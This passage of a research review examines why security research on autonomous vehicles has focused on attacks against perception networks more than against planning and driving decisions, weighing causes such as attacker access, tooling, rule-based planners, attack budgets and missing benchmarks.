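Later reviews use different criteria, so none of them directly updates the 86% figure. The closest is *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). The review started with 9,748 papers from January 2017 to January 2024 and kept the 21 that showed an attack on a deep learning component causing the vehicle itself to fail. Thirteen covered attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models and one on prediction or planning. The prediction or planning paper concerned a reinforcement-learning controller for congested traffic.

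Perception's share in this count is 62%, but the drop from 86% may not reflect a trend. The newer count requires the vehicle to fail, which excludes many perception papers because they often evaluate only the network's output. In the 2022 sample, only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection tested a whole driving system. The newer count also excludes some planning work, because attacks on planners that follow hand-written rules involve no deep learning component.

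Two more recent reviews are larger, but neither can be used to work out the ratio of research on perception to research on decisions. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) covers 48 studies and searched only for attacks on perception. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and ground robots. It traces each error through to planning and control, but excludes end-to-end driving, which it considers an unusual design. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (2025) describes the vision literature as mature and the work specific to autonomous systems as recent and fast-growing.

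The lag is clearest in security research, because research on testing also covers subjects other than perception. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) mapped 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real driving. About three quarters of them try to reduce the difference, and these concentrate on perception and on making scenarios and other road users more realistic. A large body of other work, including CAT and its successors, generates dangerous traffic to test or train a planner, with driving decisions as the main subject.

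### Security studies of planners since 2022

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the 2022 count, helped to fill the gap. It studied behavioural planning, the stage that decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes. It tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and found nine previously unknown flaws, each of which let harmless-looking objects or vehicles make the planner needlessly cautious. Eight of the flaws could keep a car from reaching its destination, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

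An adversary rewarded only for collisions would not be trained to find any of these flaws. Wan and colleagues chose to study excessive caution because they expected companies to respond to several fatal crashes by making their planners as conservative as possible. Their findings support rewarding an adversary for lost progress as well as for crashes, as ADV-0 does.

Kim and colleagues also cite two 2022 papers on attacks against trajectory prediction and a 2023 security paper, *Discovering adversarial driving maneuvers against autonomous vehicles*. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Crash* that research on such manoeuvres has shown that a hostile vehicle can cause collisions through the way it drives. The adversarial cars in the reinforcement learning studies work the same way, though some also serve as training partners.

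The 2026 papers are harder to classify as work on perception or on decisions, because an end-to-end network has no separate planner. Sun and colleagues influenced a driving system through its camera, but they aimed to change where the car went over a whole journey. In simulation, the car ended up at the wrong destination in 34 of 39 cases. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the cameras of two end-to-end systems and measured how well each drove. The driving score fell by as much as 99%, although they tested on a single simulated route of 1.1 kilometres.

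### Causes with evidence behind them

The best available evidence of why researchers chose their topics is their own reports of the obstacles they met, together with patterns in paper counts that would follow from a proposed cause. Paper counts alone cannot show the researchers' reasons.

Shen and colleagues suggest that work on driving decisions lags because attackers have less direct access to the planner. Someone standing by the road can put an object in front of a camera, but can reach the planner only through what perception reports. The attacks in their sample fit this account. About 63% changed something in the physical surroundings, 28% interfered with a sensor, and only 11% required access to the car's software. (The exact figures add up to slightly over 100%, so one or more papers must have used two routes.) They also suggest that an attacker could get around the problem by controlling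 a real road user that perception detects correctly. An adversary driving a neighbouring car does this, so limited access made planners less convenient to attack, but not impossible.

Perception researchers also had ready-made tools. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the fast gradient sign method, which turns an image x into

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇g(x)).

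Here g is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the network's error on that image. The gradient ∇g gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise g, and ε is the perturbation budget. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, a pixel at 120 becomes 112 or 128. The attacker needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, used existing videos of road traffic to attack the network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. When the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres, the strongest attack changed the network's distance estimate by 34 metres on average, while random noise changed it by 0.3 metres. The study needed only the videos, the network and a measure of error. However, a recording does not change in response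 to the network's mistakes, so these errors do not show whether a car would have crashed.

Scoring a driving decision takes much longer than scoring a perception output. Sahu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. Each score requires a whole simulated drive, and an attacker can't tell from it which moment of the drive to change, so a learning adversary has to work that out over many drives.

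Researchers' choices of what to test fit this difference in effort. In the 2022 sample, 90.5% of the work tested a component alone and 25.4% tested a whole driving system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the most frequent targets were image-processing networks, for which attack methods already existed. They also noticed that researchers preferred networks trained by supervised learning (on examples with correct answers) to those trained by reinforcement learning.

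Effort cannot fully explain the lag. In the reviews that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, every attack paper on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system. Drones, like cars, move and respond to their surroundings. A full-size test car costs far more, about $250,000 by Shen and colleagues' estimate, but a simulator avoids that expense. Researchers who came to driving from image recognition may have kept using the testing methods they knew.

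That habit also weakens perception research, because fooling a detector does not always change how the car drives. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even an attack that fools the detector up to 98% of the time may not disrupt tracking. Perception research is therefore ahead partly because of results whose effect on driving is unknown.

Another well-supported cause is the design of planners in those years. According to Wan and colleagues, industrial planners in 2022 generally followed programmed rules, while learned planners were experimental. Many learned planners drove only in racing simulators or could not handle junctions, pedestrians or traffic rules. Researchers studying the security of AI in a realistic car would therefore have found many neural networks in perception but hardly any in planning.

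Rules also make gradient methods much less useful. A planner that enters any gap of at least 3 metres would enter both a 5-metre gap and a 3.1-metre gap, so its decisions alone would not show a tester which gap is closer to being refused. Wan and colleagues dealt with this by measuring inside the program how close each decision was to changing, which here would be 2 metres and 0.1 metres. When they replaced the main parts of their method one at a time, including this measure, the search became significantly worse for almost all of the nine flaws, and on average it took more than 3.5 times as long or failed altogether. Standard testing tools were evidently a poor fit for planners, and this experiment is the most direct evidence for any of the causes of the lag.

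Wan and colleagues also had to define a wrong decision. A detector that misses a stop sign has made an error, but stopping for an object can be right or wrong depending on where the object is and what else is happening. They wrote conditions, based on ordinary driving norms, under which a planner should keep to its decision, and they treated abandoning it as a flaw. Researchers have to work out such conditions for each type of situation, whereas one set of labelled images can serve hundreds of perception studies.

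Reinforcement learning reduces this work because the reward already ranks one drive above another, but a tester still has to decide whether the policy could have avoided a given crash. Nearly all the attacks from Mei and colleagues' original generator were survivable, so unavoidable crashes complicate the research but don't make it impractical, and they probably explain little of the gap.

### Plausible causes with weaker support

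Perception research has an accepted way to limit an attack. Yan and Yin define this limit as a maximum distance between the original and the altered input, which another group can reproduce exactly. One attack by Sahu and colleagues, for example, changed pixel values by at most 4 or 8. No comparable number exists for how aggressive a driver can reasonably be. ARC limits the speed and braking of the car in front, ADV-0 penalizes its adversary for departing from natural traffic, and Mei and colleagues require that an expert driver could survive the scenario. A policy that is robust under one of these limits may fail under another, and the limits cannot be converted into one another.

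This difference may not have held back research on decisions very much. Half of the attacks in the 2022 sample altered the surface of a physical object, such as a sign or a vehicle. A per-pixel budget means little for these attacks, because the attacker can repaint one area completely. According to Shen and colleagues, only a few of these papers limited the change to make it less conspicuous. Physical attacks on perception became the most popular kind without an agreed budget, so attacks on planning could presumably have grown without one too.

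The instability of training two learners at once can also explain only part of the gap. It makes adversarial training of a driving policy difficult, but someone who attacks a finished planner trains at most one learner, because the planner stays fixed. Instability therefore cannot explain why there were no planning attacks in 2022.

It may help to explain why adversarial training became routine for image networks first. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for perception is also a min-max problem:

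min over θ of the average of ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for its error and δ for a change to the image x within the budget. The structure is the same as in RARL, but the usual adversary is only a short calculation, repeated from scratch for every image. It has no weights of its own and no earlier strategy to return to, so it cannot chase the network round in circles as a second learner can. Perception does share one of the drawbacks, since Chen and colleagues note that adversarial training may make a network less accurate on unaltered images.

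There is stronger evidence that a common benchmark is lacking than that its absence contributes to the gap. In the 2022 review, at most 7 of 34 papers from security conferences had released their code, compared with over half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Shen and colleagues argue that results for whole driving systems are comparable only if the scenarios and measures are the same, so they built a shared simulation platform. Results for driving policies have also been hard to compare, as DARRL's conflicting results in the two left-turn studies showed.

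Even if researchers chose a common simulator, its results might not hold on real vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to evidence that two simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and that failures found in simulation recur only partly on physical vehicles. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured agreement with reality in more than one respect, such as sensor data and driving behaviour together. A planner that fails in a simulator may therefore have a real flaw or may be responding to a mistake in the simulated traffic, whereas perception researchers can at least begin with photographs of real roads.

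Even so, the lack of shared benchmarks could be either a cause or a result of the field's small size. Benchmarks help a field grow, but a small field has less reason to build them. CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV all used Waymo scenes, which gives work on recorded traffic something close to a shared benchmark, but this came after interest in the topic had grown.

Secrecy is the weakest of the proposed causes because it also applies to perception. Two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 sample assumed complete knowledge of the system, which outsiders have of neither commercial planners nor commercial perception systems. Perception researchers worked around this by studying public detectors such as YOLO, and Apollo and Autoware offered public planners too. Secrecy may become a bigger obstacle as companies replace programmed planners with learned ones, because an outsider can guess the rules of the road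 but not the weights of a private network.

### What the counts miss inside companies

Programmed planners are becoming an outdated explanation for the lag, now that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve train their networks end to end. In such a system, a hostile driver and a doctored sign both influence the same network. Reviews that assume the older design, such as the one by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, will cover less and less of the problem.

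A company can also train its planner against hostile simulated traffic for years without publishing a paper that any of these reviews would include. A company that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily train an adversary, since Gigaflow's policy learned to drive without one. The counts cover only published research, so they cannot show whether planners in commercial cars have had less adversarial training than perception systems.
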